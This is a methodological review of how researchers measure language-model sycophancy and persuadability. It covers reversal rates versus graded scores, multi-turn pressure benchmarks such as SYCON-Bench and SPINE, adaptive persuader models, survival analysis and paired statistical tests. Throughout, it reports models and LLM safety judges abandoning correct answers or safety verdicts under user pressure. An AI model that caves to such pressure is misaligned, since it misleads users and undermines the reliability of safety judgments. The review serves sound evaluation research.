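
| Shift in the underlying score | Verdicts that reverse | Ratings that move at least two places |
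|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 100% |

The underlying scores move by the same amount on both scales, but small shifts reverse only verdicts, while large shifts reverse more ratings than verdicts. (If moves between an end of the scale and the midpoint didn't count, the last two figures for ratings would be 20% and 40%.) The gap would therefore narrow over ten turns if repeated challenges simply pushed the scores further. The paper may still be right about gradual drift, but the average rating after each turn would be better evidence for it than a count of two-place moves.

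The choice of scale can also change which challenge looks strongest. After ten turns on the safety dataset AEGIS, mild doubt had reversed 33.4% of verdicts and claimed consensus 30.7%, so the two seemed about equally effective. For ratings, the figures were 13.6% for mild doubt and 48.2% for claimed consensus.

Reversals of verdicts were more often towards the restrictive answer, such as "unsafe" or "toxic", while reversals of ratings were more often towards the permissive one. The paper suggests that a judge can become more permissive in small steps on a rating scale but must change a verdict all at once. The judge's initial answers may also contribute to the difference, since a judge that first calls most responses safe has more chances to move towards "unsafe". Dividing the number of reversals in each direction by the number of judgments that could have moved that way would remove this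 effect.

The same caution applies to the study's figures on harm. For the five datasets with reference answers, 56% to 63% of reversals under the first five kinds of challenge moved away from the correct answer, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. These shares are above half, so judges lost more right answers than they gained, and the challenges reduced accuracy overall. The paper further concludes that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment, but the shares don't establish this, because they also depend on how many first verdicts were right.

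The balance significantly favoured corrections in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge, and all 3 used ratings. The paper says challenges reduced accuracy in the other 57, but accuracy did not necessarily fall wherever the balance failed to significantly favour corrections.

The best predictor of a reversal tested in *Jagged Judges* was another graded measure, the size of the majority among the nine judges before any challenge. Its average rank correlation with an item's reversal rate had a magnitude of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for a judge's consistency over identical repeats. Those repeats rarely differed, which may have weakened the second correlation.

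### Yes-or-no questions

The wording of the answer options can distort a model's verdict even when no one challenges it. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should answer "no" when asked whether it opposes that action. Huang tested ten models in 23 configurations for this kind of consistency, in 1.35 million trials, including the ratings.

In a yes-or-no question, an answer may reflect the model's opinion, a preference for the word "yes" or "no", or a preference for the first or second option. Huang varied the question and the order of the options separately. Let $d_1$ be the model's lean towards "yes", averaged over matched questions about approval and opposition, when "yes" comes first, and $d_2$ the same lean when "no" comes first. Then

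$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a $d_1$ of −0.91, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible lean. A lean towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a lean towards the second option accounted for −0.21. These effects are several times as large as the variation between rating forms, so Huang attributes most of the disagreement between ratings and verdicts to the yes-or-no format.

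Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. GPT-5.6 Luna had hardly any lean in the yes-or-no test (−0.08), but with A and B it leaned strongly toward whichever option affirmed the question (+0.42). An ordinary yes-or-no test can't separate a lean toward affirming from a lean toward the word "yes", because affirming the question always means answering "yes". In this model, a lean against the word "yes" may have offset the lean toward affirming.

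Comparing answers before and after a challenge would cancel out some of the lean if it stayed constant, but Huang and Zhang found that a challenge can change it. The lean shifted towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and challenge, and towards "yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26.4 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a study that used only one phrasing, about half of that, or 13 points, could look like a change of moral opinion. Asking both "was it wrong?" and "was it acceptable?" and averaging the results removes the error if it affects both phrasings equally. The correction is incomplete when one phrasing already gets nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no" answers.

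The answer format also affected comparisons between models. Huang and Zhang collected free replies, yes-or-no answers and choices between two lettered verdicts. Each pair of formats ranked the models similarly for challenges that stated an opinion, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.93. The rankings agreed less for challenges that only disputed the answer, where the average correlations were 0.30 to 0.63.

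Letting the model answer in its own words avoids the problem, but a person or a program then has to classify the reply. Huang used models from two families as classifiers, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. The resulting positions also correlated strongly with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

### Comparing a shift with a rational one

A graded score measures how far a model's judgment moved but not how far it should have moved. BASIL, by Atwell and colleagues, addresses this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The study applied the rule to forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgments and judgments of what is acceptable in different cultures.

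They asked each model for the probability of a claim $X$, the probability of some evidence $E$ if $X$ were true, and the probability of $E$ if $X$ were false. From these, they calculated what the model should believe after learning $E$:

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))}.$$

They also asked the model directly for its probability after learning $E$, using three prompts: one with no opinion, one in which an unnamed third party predicts $X$, and one in which the user predicts $X$. The last two prompts contain the same opinion, so the difference between the model's answers to them estimates the effect of hearing it from the user.

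Suppose a model assigns $X$ a probability of 60%, and assigns the evidence a 50% chance of appearing if $X$ is true and a 25% chance if $X$ is false. If the evidence appears, the probability of $X$ should rise to $0.30/(0.30 + 0.10)$, or 75%. Suppose the model instead gives 80% when no one offers an opinion, 84% when a third party predicts $X$ and 92% when the user does. The user effect is the difference between the last two, or 8 points. The distance from the rational answer grows from 5 points when no one offers an opinion to 17 when the user does.

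Another model might react too weakly to the evidence and give 65%, 68% and 74%. Its user effect is 6 points, but that shift brings it within a point of the rational answer. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason. They found clear evidence that models shifted towards users' opinions, and most models that already overreacted to evidence made significantly larger errors as a result.

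The method needs no answer key, so it suits moral questions. However, it tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model with absurd but consistent beliefs would score well. The rational answer also accounts for the evidence but not the opinion. If a user is likely to know something about the subject, moving a little towards their view may be reasonable, but the method would usually count this as an error if the model had already reached the rational answer. The third-party condition corrects for this only if the user and the third party are equally likely to be right.

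### Reversal and degree in people

Experiments on people often record the size of a change as well as its direction. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people about two versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves five. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), read an argument by ChatGPT against their own view and rated it again. Because the scale has no midpoint, every rating judges the sacrifice either appropriate or inappropriate, and any change that crosses between 3 and 4 is a reversal.

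About a third of participants reversed their judgment, 32.3% in the switch dilemma and 36.9% in the footbridge dilemma. People aged 65 or over tended to reverse more often than younger adults. The age difference was clearest in how much judgments changed, and the older group changed significantly more in the switch dilemma. This fits the idea that a graded measure can detect a difference that a count of reversals measures less precisely. But the researchers describe their tests as exploratory, and no group rated the dilemmas twice without reading an argument.

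The researchers calculated that their sample could reliably detect a difference in reversal rates only if it was large, with an odds ratio of about 3.45 (for example, 50% against 78%). They also calculated that 98 people would be enough to detect a conventional medium-sized effect on the degree of change.

The degree of change also needs a consistent direction. Tamura and colleagues define it as the second rating minus the first, but their arguments pushed people who found the sacrifice appropriate down the scale and everyone else up. If these signed changes were averaged, the two groups' shifts would partly cancel out. Counting every move towards the argument as positive avoids this.

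*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) used a finer scale with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, talked to Gemini 3 Pro and rated it again. Researchers can use such ratings to calculate both the average shift and the share of people who crossed the midpoint. The study also asked participants to commit to an action and to commit money, since a change of belief might not affect what people do. The control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so subtracting their results isolates what the conversation added to one-sided information, which may be less than its full persuasive effect.

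Messages can rank differently by the average size of the change they produce than by the share of people they move. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), an argument written by a person moved participants' ratings further on average than one written by a language model (0.833 points compared with 0.721), but the model's argument moved a larger share of participants in the intended direction. A few large changes can raise the average without changing the share much. This share differs from a reversal rate because it includes people who moved slightly without changing sides.

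### When to report which

A reversal rate is the natural measure when a system acts on the verdict. A moderation system either removes a post or leaves it up, so the user who posted it gains nothing if an appeal lowers the system's confidence in removal from 95% to 80%. A statistically significant shift of two points on a hundred-point scale may have no practical effect. The reversal rate also doesn't require anyone to decide whether the step from 3 to 4 on a rating scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

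Graded scores also have problems. If a model states a confidence of 90% or 95% for almost everything, it is effectively using a two-point scale. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a challenge raises half of a model's ratings by 20 points and lowers the other half by 20, the average shift is zero. The average size of the shifts, ignoring direction, would reveal these changes, but it has to be compared with a control because random variation also produces shifts.

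The size of a change still matters when a study counts changes between categories. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on factual questions. Persuasion succeeded on a factual question if the model abandoned the right answer for a wrong one. On matters of opinion, the options were support, neutral and oppose, and the target was always the next position along. Moving from support to neutral may be a smaller change than giving up a right answer, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers also scored opinions from 1 to 5 as a check.

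A graded measure is the better main outcome for detecting a small effect, or for comparing models whose scores start at different distances from the cut. For decisions, the main outcome should be the reversal rate, and researchers should also report the starting scores so that readers can see how many verdicts were close. Researchers who test both should ask for verdicts and ratings in separate copies of the conversation, since *Jagged Judges* shows that a cut applied to ratings may not reproduce the verdicts a model would give. They should also choose the main outcome and any threshold before they see the results, so that they can't report whichever measure gives the larger effect.

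## Studies that repeat the challenge over many turns

A user may dispute a verdict five or twenty times, and a researcher can record the model's verdict after each message. Each item then produces a sequence of verdicts, which researchers summarise in several ways.

### Four outcomes from the same sequence

The table shows two invented models that judge the same five items and then face six challenges on each. H means the verdict after a challenge matches the first verdict, and R means it is reversed.

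| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | H H H R R R | R H R H R H |
| Item 2 | H H H H R R | R R H H H H |
| Item 3 | H H H H R R | H R R R R R |
| Item 4 | H H H H H R | H H H H H H |
| Item 5 | H H H H H H | H H H H H H |
| **Reversed at the last turn** | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| **Ever reversed** | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| **Average turn of first reversal** | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| **Changes of verdict per item** | 0.8 | 1.8 |

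Model B looks firmer on the first two outcomes, and model A looks firmer on the last two. The last row counts every change of verdict from one turn to the next, including returns to the first verdict, so model B has six changes on item 1 alone even though its final verdict there matches its first.

The best outcome measure depends on how people will use the verdict. If a system acts on the model's final verdict, the last turn matters. If a user can keep appealing until the answer is favourable, one reversal is enough, so "ever reversed" is the better measure.

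"Ever reversed" is also the outcome that chance inflates most. Suppose a model first gives its usual verdict, then has an independent 5% chance of giving the other verdict at each later turn. After ten later turns, about 40% of items will have reversed at least once ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), but only 5% will be reversed at the last turn. A control for this outcome therefore needs as many neutral follow-ups as there are challenges.

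### SYCON-Bench

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models on SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. In 100 of these, which are debates, the model is given a position to defend and the user sends the same disagreement four times. The other 400 open with a question that assumes a stereotype or a false claim is true, followed by four fixed types of challenge, such as an appeal to personal experience. GPT-4o labels whether the model holds the expected position in each reply.

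The benchmark has two measures. Turn of Flip is the first turn at which a reply departs from the expected position, averaged over conversations. Number of Flip is the number of times the position changes from one reply to the next, which can't exceed four. Hong and colleagues report it only for the debates.

The definition of Turn of Flip doesn't give a value for conversations without a flip, and later papers describe the measure inconsistently. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) defines it as the number of turns before the first change, while *FIGS* defines it as the round in which the change happens, which gives a score one higher. The published scores fit the first definition, since Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.83 in the debates, which would be impossible if a flip in the first reply counted as 1. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never flipped and averaged 4.97, so a conversation without a flip apparently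 scores 5.

If that reading is right, Qwen2.5 7B failed to argue its assigned position in at least 17% of its first replies, before the user had disagreed. On the stereotype questions, its Turn of Flip averaged 0.72, so it failed in at least 28% of first replies. Turn of Flip therefore counts both reversals under pressure and failures that occurred before any challenge.

The same model changed sides 2.63 times per debate. A program that tossed a coin at each turn would hold its position for about 0.97 turns and change sides 2.0 times, so this model's first flip is a poor guide to its final position. Across the 11 models with both scores, though, a model that held out longer never changed sides more often than one that gave way sooner, so counting the changes added little to the ranking.

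An average of this kind also hides how failures are spread across conversations. A score of 3 could mean that a model held its position for exactly three turns every time, or that it failed at once in 40% of conversations and never failed in the rest. *FIGS* also objects that the user in SYCON-Bench never offers a valid reason to change position, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model accepts valid corrections.

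### A separate check after each turn

Hong and colleagues read the verdict from the model's reply to the user. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, instead asked the original yes-or-no question separately after each of four persuasive messages and took the answer from the probability of the first token. They did this because a reply may reject an argument even though the model's answer has shifted. They left the check out of the conversation so that it couldn't affect later turns.

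One study tested six models on 1,236 questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, all of which GPT-4o could answer with at least 95% confidence. Its robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of items on which the model was right at first and wrong by the fourth message. GPT-4o mini scored 84.0% on general knowledge and 88.2% on hate speech, but only 42.9% on medicine. Llama 3.2 3B scored under 5% on all three, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message. These figures come from the study's baseline condition, which isn't a control because it uses persuasive messages, though without added tactics.

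The published formula divides by all the items, including those the model first got wrong, so an item that was wrong from the start can never lower the robustness score. Under this formula, Llama 3.2 3B could score 1.5% on medicine only if it first answered at least 98.5% of those questions correctly. That seems high for such a small model, so the researchers may have divided by the number of correct first answers instead.

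They also report an average end turn, described as the average turn at which a change occurs. It ranges from 1.1 to 1.4 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 3.2 to 5.3 for GPT-4o mini. A change at the final check counts as turn 5, and items that never changed are coded as 6, so an average of 5.3 must include items that never changed. The measure therefore combines how often the model reversed with how soon it did.

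Asking models for a confidence rating at every turn may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues had the models state their confidence along with each answer. Average robustness fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, but Mistral 7B's robustness rose by 36.3 percentage points in the baseline condition on general knowledge.

### Items that never reverse

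A judgment that has not reversed by the last turn might have reversed at the next one, or never. Statisticians call such a judgment censored, because the study ended before any reversal could be seen. Survival analysis is designed for such data, and doctors use it to study how long patients live after a treatment.

Averaging the turn of first reversal over only the items that reversed underestimates how long judgments last. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, followed conversations that began with a right answer through up to eight challenges. In their test set of 140 conversations, 88 reached a wrong answer, at round 5.7 on average. The other 52 were still right after round 8. Counting those 52 as failing at round 8 raises the average to about 6.6, which is still too low because any failure among them would have come later.

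Averaging the turn of collapse over only the conversations that collapsed also gives a different answer when the study runs longer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, writing each new challenge in response to the tested model's last reply. A conversation ended when the tested model collapsed, meaning that it asserted the false claim as its own view. On 100 questions that contained a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25 within 5 turns and on 65 within 25 turns. Calculated from the published figures, the average turn of collapse was about 3.4 with the 5-turn limit and 9.2 with the 25-turn limit, for the same model in the same conversations.

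A better method looks at one turn at a time and asks how many of the items that have held so far reverse now. That share is the hazard. If $n_u$ items are still at risk at turn $u$ and $d_u$ of them reverse, the hazard is $h_u = d_u/n_u$, and the share that would hold through turn $t$ is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{u \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_u}{n_u}\right).$$

To illustrate the Kaplan–Meier curve, suppose a study challenges ten judgments six times each, but a technical fault ends two of the conversations after turn 2.

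| Turn | Still at risk | Reverse | Hazard | Share holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 80% × 75% = 60% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 60% × 75% = 45% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 45% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 45% × 67% = 30% |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 30% |

The calculation includes the two interrupted conversations only up to the point where they broke off. Counting them as judgments that held would make the share holding at the end 4 of 10, or 40%, while dropping them entirely would make it 2 of 8, or 25%. The curve gives 30%, assuming the interrupted conversations would have gone on like the others. That assumption fails if, for example, conversations tend to break off when a model starts to waver and stops giving a readable verdict.

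When every conversation without a reversal runs to the same final turn, as in SPINE, the curve is the share of items that haven't yet reversed at each turn. Its advantage in that case is that it shows the whole course of the conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) draws such curves for the safety of models that handle images, counting a failure at the first turn with a safety score below a chosen threshold. The area under the curve up to a stated turn gives a single number, the average number of turns held within that limit, which is comparable only between studies with the same limit.

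### What a hazard ratio assumes

To compare two models or challenges, researchers often divide one hazard by the other. The usual method, the Cox model, writes the hazard as

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta x},$$

where $h_0(t)$ is a baseline that can take any shape and $x$ is 1 for one condition and 0 for the other. The hazard ratio is $e^{\beta}$. It doesn't depend on $t$, so the model assumes that a condition which doubles the risk at the first turn also doubles it at the twentieth.

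SPINE's published rates allow a rough check because each model faced 100 items, so the percentages are also counts. For the questions with a false assumption, the table shows how many items collapsed in each block of five turns, out of those still holding when the block began. Items that a model got wrong at turn 1, before any challenge, count as collapses (3 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2 for GPT-5.6 Terra).

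| Turns | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 42 of 100 (42%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 1.7 |
| 6–10 | 20 of 58 (34%) | 20 of 75 (27%) | 1.3 |
| 11–15 | 8 of 38 (21%) | 8 of 55 (15%) | 1.4 |
| 16–20 | 2 of 30 (7%) | 5 of 47 (11%) | 0.6 |
| 21–25 | 2 of 28 (7%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 0.4 |

Sonnet 5 collapsed more readily than GPT-5.6 Terra early on and less readily later, so a single ratio would misdescribe both periods. The later result is based on only 16 collapses and could easily be due to chance, but the pattern was similar on the stereotype questions. By turn 5, Sonnet 5 had collapsed on 9 of these questions and GPT-5.6 Terra on none, but by turn 25 the totals were 21 and 20.

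Both models' hazards mostly fall over time. This could be because the models become firmer as the conversation continues, or only because the items most likely to reverse do so early. Suppose half of the items have a 40% chance of reversing at every turn and the other half have a 5% chance. No judgment becomes firmer, but the overall hazard falls from 22.5% at turn 1 to about 10% at turn 5, because most of the fragile items have already reversed and left the calculation.

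The shape of the hazard can also differ between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) ran 84,540 trials in which a model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. No one tried to persuade the models, so the rates don't carry over to persuasion studies, but the shapes are still informative. Some models had a nearly flat hazard, some gave in mostly at the start, and others had one peak early and another late. A single hazard ratio could not describe the difference between the last two groups.

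Li and colleagues tested the assumption and found that it failed for their most important predictor, the change in meaning from one user message to the next ($p = 0.032$). A large change was associated with a much higher risk (a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o). They conclude that abrupt shifts destabilise models. But the challenges came from eight fixed templates, so the size of the change depends largely on which template follows which. The ratio may therefore reflect the strength of particular challenges rather than the abruptness of the shift.

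Their finding about accumulated change is also hard to interpret. They call accumulated change protective, yet the quarter of conversations with the most of it, which they define as the high-risk group, failed earliest. The total can only grow as a conversation goes on, so a total measured up to the point of failure will be higher in conversations that lasted longer.

### Judgments that return to the first verdict

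A standard survival analysis treats the first reversal as final, as death is in a medical study. A model can return to its first verdict, however, as many judges did in Dutta and Moharir's sequence of three challenges. To describe this, a researcher needs two rates, the chance $a$ that a held verdict reverses at the next turn and the chance $r$ that a reversed verdict returns. If both stay constant, the share of verdicts that are reversed settles at

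$$\frac{a}{a+r}.$$

Suppose that at each turn an original judgment has a $a = 10\%$ chance of being reversed, and a reversed judgment has an $r = 30\%$ chance of being restored. About 88% of items will then have reversed at least once within 20 turns, but only about 25% will be reversed at any given turn late in the conversation. A survival curve would show 12% of judgments holding through turn 20, although about 75% would match the original judgment at that turn.

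SPINE can't estimate $r$, because each conversation stops at the first collapse. Its rates therefore give the share of conversations that ever collapsed, and the share still collapsed at turn 25 might have been lower. Some evidence suggests that models would have recovered. Tang and colleagues report that the more resistant models were also more likely to recover after a partial concession. In models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses analysed. A separate check after the collapse, like the one Huang and colleagues used, would show whether the model's answer had changed or only its reply to the user. Researchers who continue every conversation to a fixed last turn can measure both the share that ever collapsed and the share still collapsed at the end.

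### What long conversations add and confound

Long conversations reveal reversals that a single challenge misses. A single challenge would have missed all of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses on the stereotype questions. Long conversations can also show differences between models that look alike at first. By turn 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed on 51% and 50% of the false-assumption questions, but by turn 10 they had collapsed on 93% and 76%.

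More turns don't always make a harder test. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, found that pressure over several turns made the written reasoning more sycophantic on one dataset and less sycophantic on the others. In *Jagged Judges*, repeating the same mild challenge had little further effect after the second turn, while an adaptive persuader's effect kept growing through the tenth.

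When the reversal rate does rise, the cause may be the number of challenges or the content of the later ones, which usually bring new arguments. SYCON-Bench's stereotype conversations, like Dutta and Moharir's sequence, use a fixed order, with cited evidence always at turn 4. To separate these causes, researchers can randomize the order or, as in the SYCON-Bench debates, repeat one message.

Repeating a challenge also makes the conversation longer, and models can change their answers as text accumulates, even when no one argues with them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after reading political texts. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers. On conservative topics, longer reading generally produced larger shifts, but longer texts also contain more argument. A control with neutral text of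 the same length would separate the effect of length from that of argument.

Grading errors also add up over a long conversation. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of firm replies would record a collapse within 25 turns in about 22% of conversations in which the model never gave way, close to GPT-5.6 Terra's rate on stereotypes. The real error rate on those replies was probably lower, since the grader flagged none of the first 500. Tang and colleagues found 88% agreement between the grader and a human on 100 replies, but that sample is too small to rule out a 1% error rate.

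An adaptive persuader creates a further problem. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts produced a collapse rate of 20% by turn 5. When a model wrote the challenges as the conversation went on but kept to the same four strategies, the rate was 33%, and with the full menu of 24 tactics it was 50%. Adaptation and variety thus both seem to make the test harder. (Before any challenge, DeepSeek failed to state the correct position on 8% of the items in the main run, so the proportional gap between scripts and adaptive pressure is probably larger than these figures suggest.)

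But each tested model then faces different messages. A model that holds its position faces more arguments than one that yields immediately, and the persuader may be better at answering one model's style of reply than another's. The results also depend on the persuader. When the weaker Haiku 4.5 replaced Sonnet 5 in that role, DeepSeek's rate of collapse by turn 25 fell from 92% to 75%. Sonnet 5 was a persuader, the grader and one of the tested models, which is another reason to be cautious about its ranking.

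When the persuader adapts to the conversation, it is also hard to compare types of challenge within it. In SPINE, the tested model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals and 20.0% of appeals to faulty logic. But the persuader chose when to use each type, and it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. Choosing the type at random at each turn would remove this bias.

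To compare models fairly, a researcher can save the messages a persuader wrote against one model and replay them to all the others, using neutral follow-ups in a matching set of conversations. Some replayed messages will fit badly because they respond to something another model wrote, so the reversal rates will probably understate what an adaptive persuader could achieve. Reporting results for both replayed and adaptive messages would show how much of the difference between models comes from the messages each one happened to receive.

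## Tests and effect sizes for comparing conditions

Most persuasion studies put the same items through every condition. A researcher who challenges the same 200 verdicts in two ways has 200 pairs of outcomes, which require different tests and confidence intervals than two separate groups of 200 would.

### Paired and unpaired tests on the same data

In the 200-item example, challenge A reversed 60 verdicts and challenge B reversed 44. The usual test for two separate groups divides the difference between the rates by its standard error:

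$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.22}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \dfrac{0.22 \times 0.78}{200}}} = \frac{0.08}{0.0437} \approx 1.83.$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.07, which by convention isn't significant.

McNemar's test, designed for paired outcomes, uses only the discordant pairs. With $b = 28$ items that reversed only under A and $c = 12$ that reversed only under B,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{16^2}{40} = 6.4,$$

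and the p-value is about 0.011. The earlier coin-toss calculation, which gave about 0.017, is the exact version of this test.

The tests give different p-values because the first one treats reversals under A and B as independent. But some items are easy to reverse whatever the message. These items raise both rates, so their influence largely cancels in the difference. If only 13 items had reversed under both challenges, as we'd expect if reversals were independent, the discordant pairs would have numbered 47 and 31, and McNemar's test would also have given a p-value of about 0.07.

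The interval for the difference should use the pairing too. With $N$ items, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{40 - 1.28}}{200} = 0.031,$$

so the difference is 8 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 2 to 14. The unpaired formula gives an interval from −0.6 to 16.6. To get the narrower interval from separate groups, the researcher would need about twice as many items in each.

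Subtracting the control rate from both conditions changes nothing here. The excess rates are 22 and 14 points, and their difference is still 8.

### Versions of McNemar's test

Researchers often choose the exact McNemar test because it sounds safest, but a test that rarely raises false alarms also misses more real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of such studies. The exact test did so in 2.0% on average and never in more than 3.7%.

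They recommend the mid-p value, which is the exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. In the 200-item example, a split of exactly 28 to 12 has a probability of 0.0051, so the mid-p value is $0.0166 - 0.0051 = 0.0115$. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario. The ordinary chi-squared version averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 points. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for assessing medical AI, also notes that analysts often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples.

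The choice between the exact test and its mid-p version can decide whether a result counts as significant at the 0.05 level. In one medical dataset that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053, and the mid-p version gives 0.035.

Software may make this choice for the researcher. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models. The library uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and a chi-squared test with a continuity correction otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both tests. On the 200-item example, the corrected test gives a p-value of 0.018, while the uncorrected test gives 0.011.

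No version of McNemar's test has much power when there are very few discordant pairs. If four items reverse under a challenge and none under the control, the exact p-value is 0.125 and the mid-p value is 0.0625, no matter how many items hold in both conditions.

### Five effect sizes for one difference

A p-value doesn't show how large a difference is. Papers on persuasion use at least five measures of size, which give very different numbers on the same 200 items. Two of these measures use odds, the number of reversals divided by the number of holds.

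| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30% − 22% | 8 points |
| Risk ratio | 30% / 22% | 1.36 |
| Marginal odds ratio | (60/140) / (44/156) | 1.52 |
| Discordant-pair odds ratio | 28 / 12 | 2.33 |
| Cohen's h | $2\arcsin\sqrt{0.30} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.22}$ | 0.18 |

A reader who meets the 2.33 alone might suppose that A reverses more than twice as many verdicts as B. It reverses 36% more.

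The measures diverge further near 0% and 100%. Each row below has the same 8-point difference.

| Reversal rates | Risk ratio | Marginal odds ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 22% | 1.36 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| 9% and 1% | 9.0 | 9.8 | 0.41 |
| 99% and 91% | 1.09 | 9.8 | 0.41 |
| 8% and 0% | undefined | undefined | 0.57 |

The difference in points doesn't show that a rise from 1% to 9% multiplies the number of reversals by nine. The risk ratio does, but its value depends on whether we count reversals or holds. In the third row, the stronger challenge produces only 1.09 times as many reversals as the weaker one, yet nine times as many verdicts hold under the weaker one. The odds ratio is the same for matching changes at either end of the scale, but readers easily mistake it for a risk ratio, which is much closer to 1 when reversals are common.

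Cohen's h gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, and it is defined even when one rate is zero. Dutta and Moharir used it in their study, where the neutral follow-up reversed no verdicts. Compared with that zero rate, their published rates imply an h of about 1.55 for the 49% average reversal rate and 2.07 for the 74% rate under appeals to authority. However, h does not translate directly into a number of reversed verdicts. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels are not based on evidence about which reversal rates matter in practice.

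The discordant-pair odds ratio leaves out every item that behaved the same way in both conditions. With 28 and 12 discordant pairs, the ratio is 2.33 whether the study has 200 items or 20,000, although with 20,000 items the two conditions would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The discordant-pair ratio estimates how much the odds of reversal change on a given item, while the marginal odds ratio compares averages over all the items. Suppose half of the items reverse 5% of the time under B, the other half reverse 80% of the time, and A quadruples the odds on every item. A's rates are then 17% and 94%. The average rates are 42.5% for B and 55.8% for A, so the marginal odds ratio is 1.7 rather than 4.

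Fagerland and colleagues note that the McNemar statistic is the same whichever question the researcher has in mind, so readers can't tell from the p-value which odds ratio the researcher means. For most purposes, a paper should report both rates and their difference in percentage points, with a confidence interval for paired data. Listing the four counts from the paired table takes one line and lets readers calculate any other measure.

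### Opposite results in two small models

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, based their analysis on discordant pairs. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer in four separate copies of the conversation. Each copy used a different challenge: doubt, an appeal to authority, an emotional appeal or a claim that others disagreed. The main analysis covers the questions that each model first answered correctly, 159 for Qwen and 164 for Llama.

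The models switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of conversations, so they look almost identical in an overall comparison, but the paired tests show that they differ.

| Model | Reversed under doubt | Reversed under emotional appeal | Discordant pairs | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79 of 159 | 60 of 159 | 32 and 13 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 of 164 | 86 of 164 | 8 and 32 | below 0.001 |

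Doubt was the more effective challenge against Qwen, and the emotional appeal was more effective against Llama. Llama's effect looks much larger when measured by the odds ratio from discordant pairs (4.0 compared with 2.5), but the two effects are closer in percentage points (14.6 and 11.9).

These figures depend on what counts as a reversal. Aamir and Bin Adil counted only switches to a definite wrong answer, and separately counted replies in which the model dropped its answer without giving another. Llama did that 24 times after doubt and 12 times after the emotional appeal. If we count those replies as reversals, Llama's difference between the two challenges halves to 7.3 points. Qwen rarely dropped an answer without replacing it, and its difference would grow slightly, to 14.5 points.

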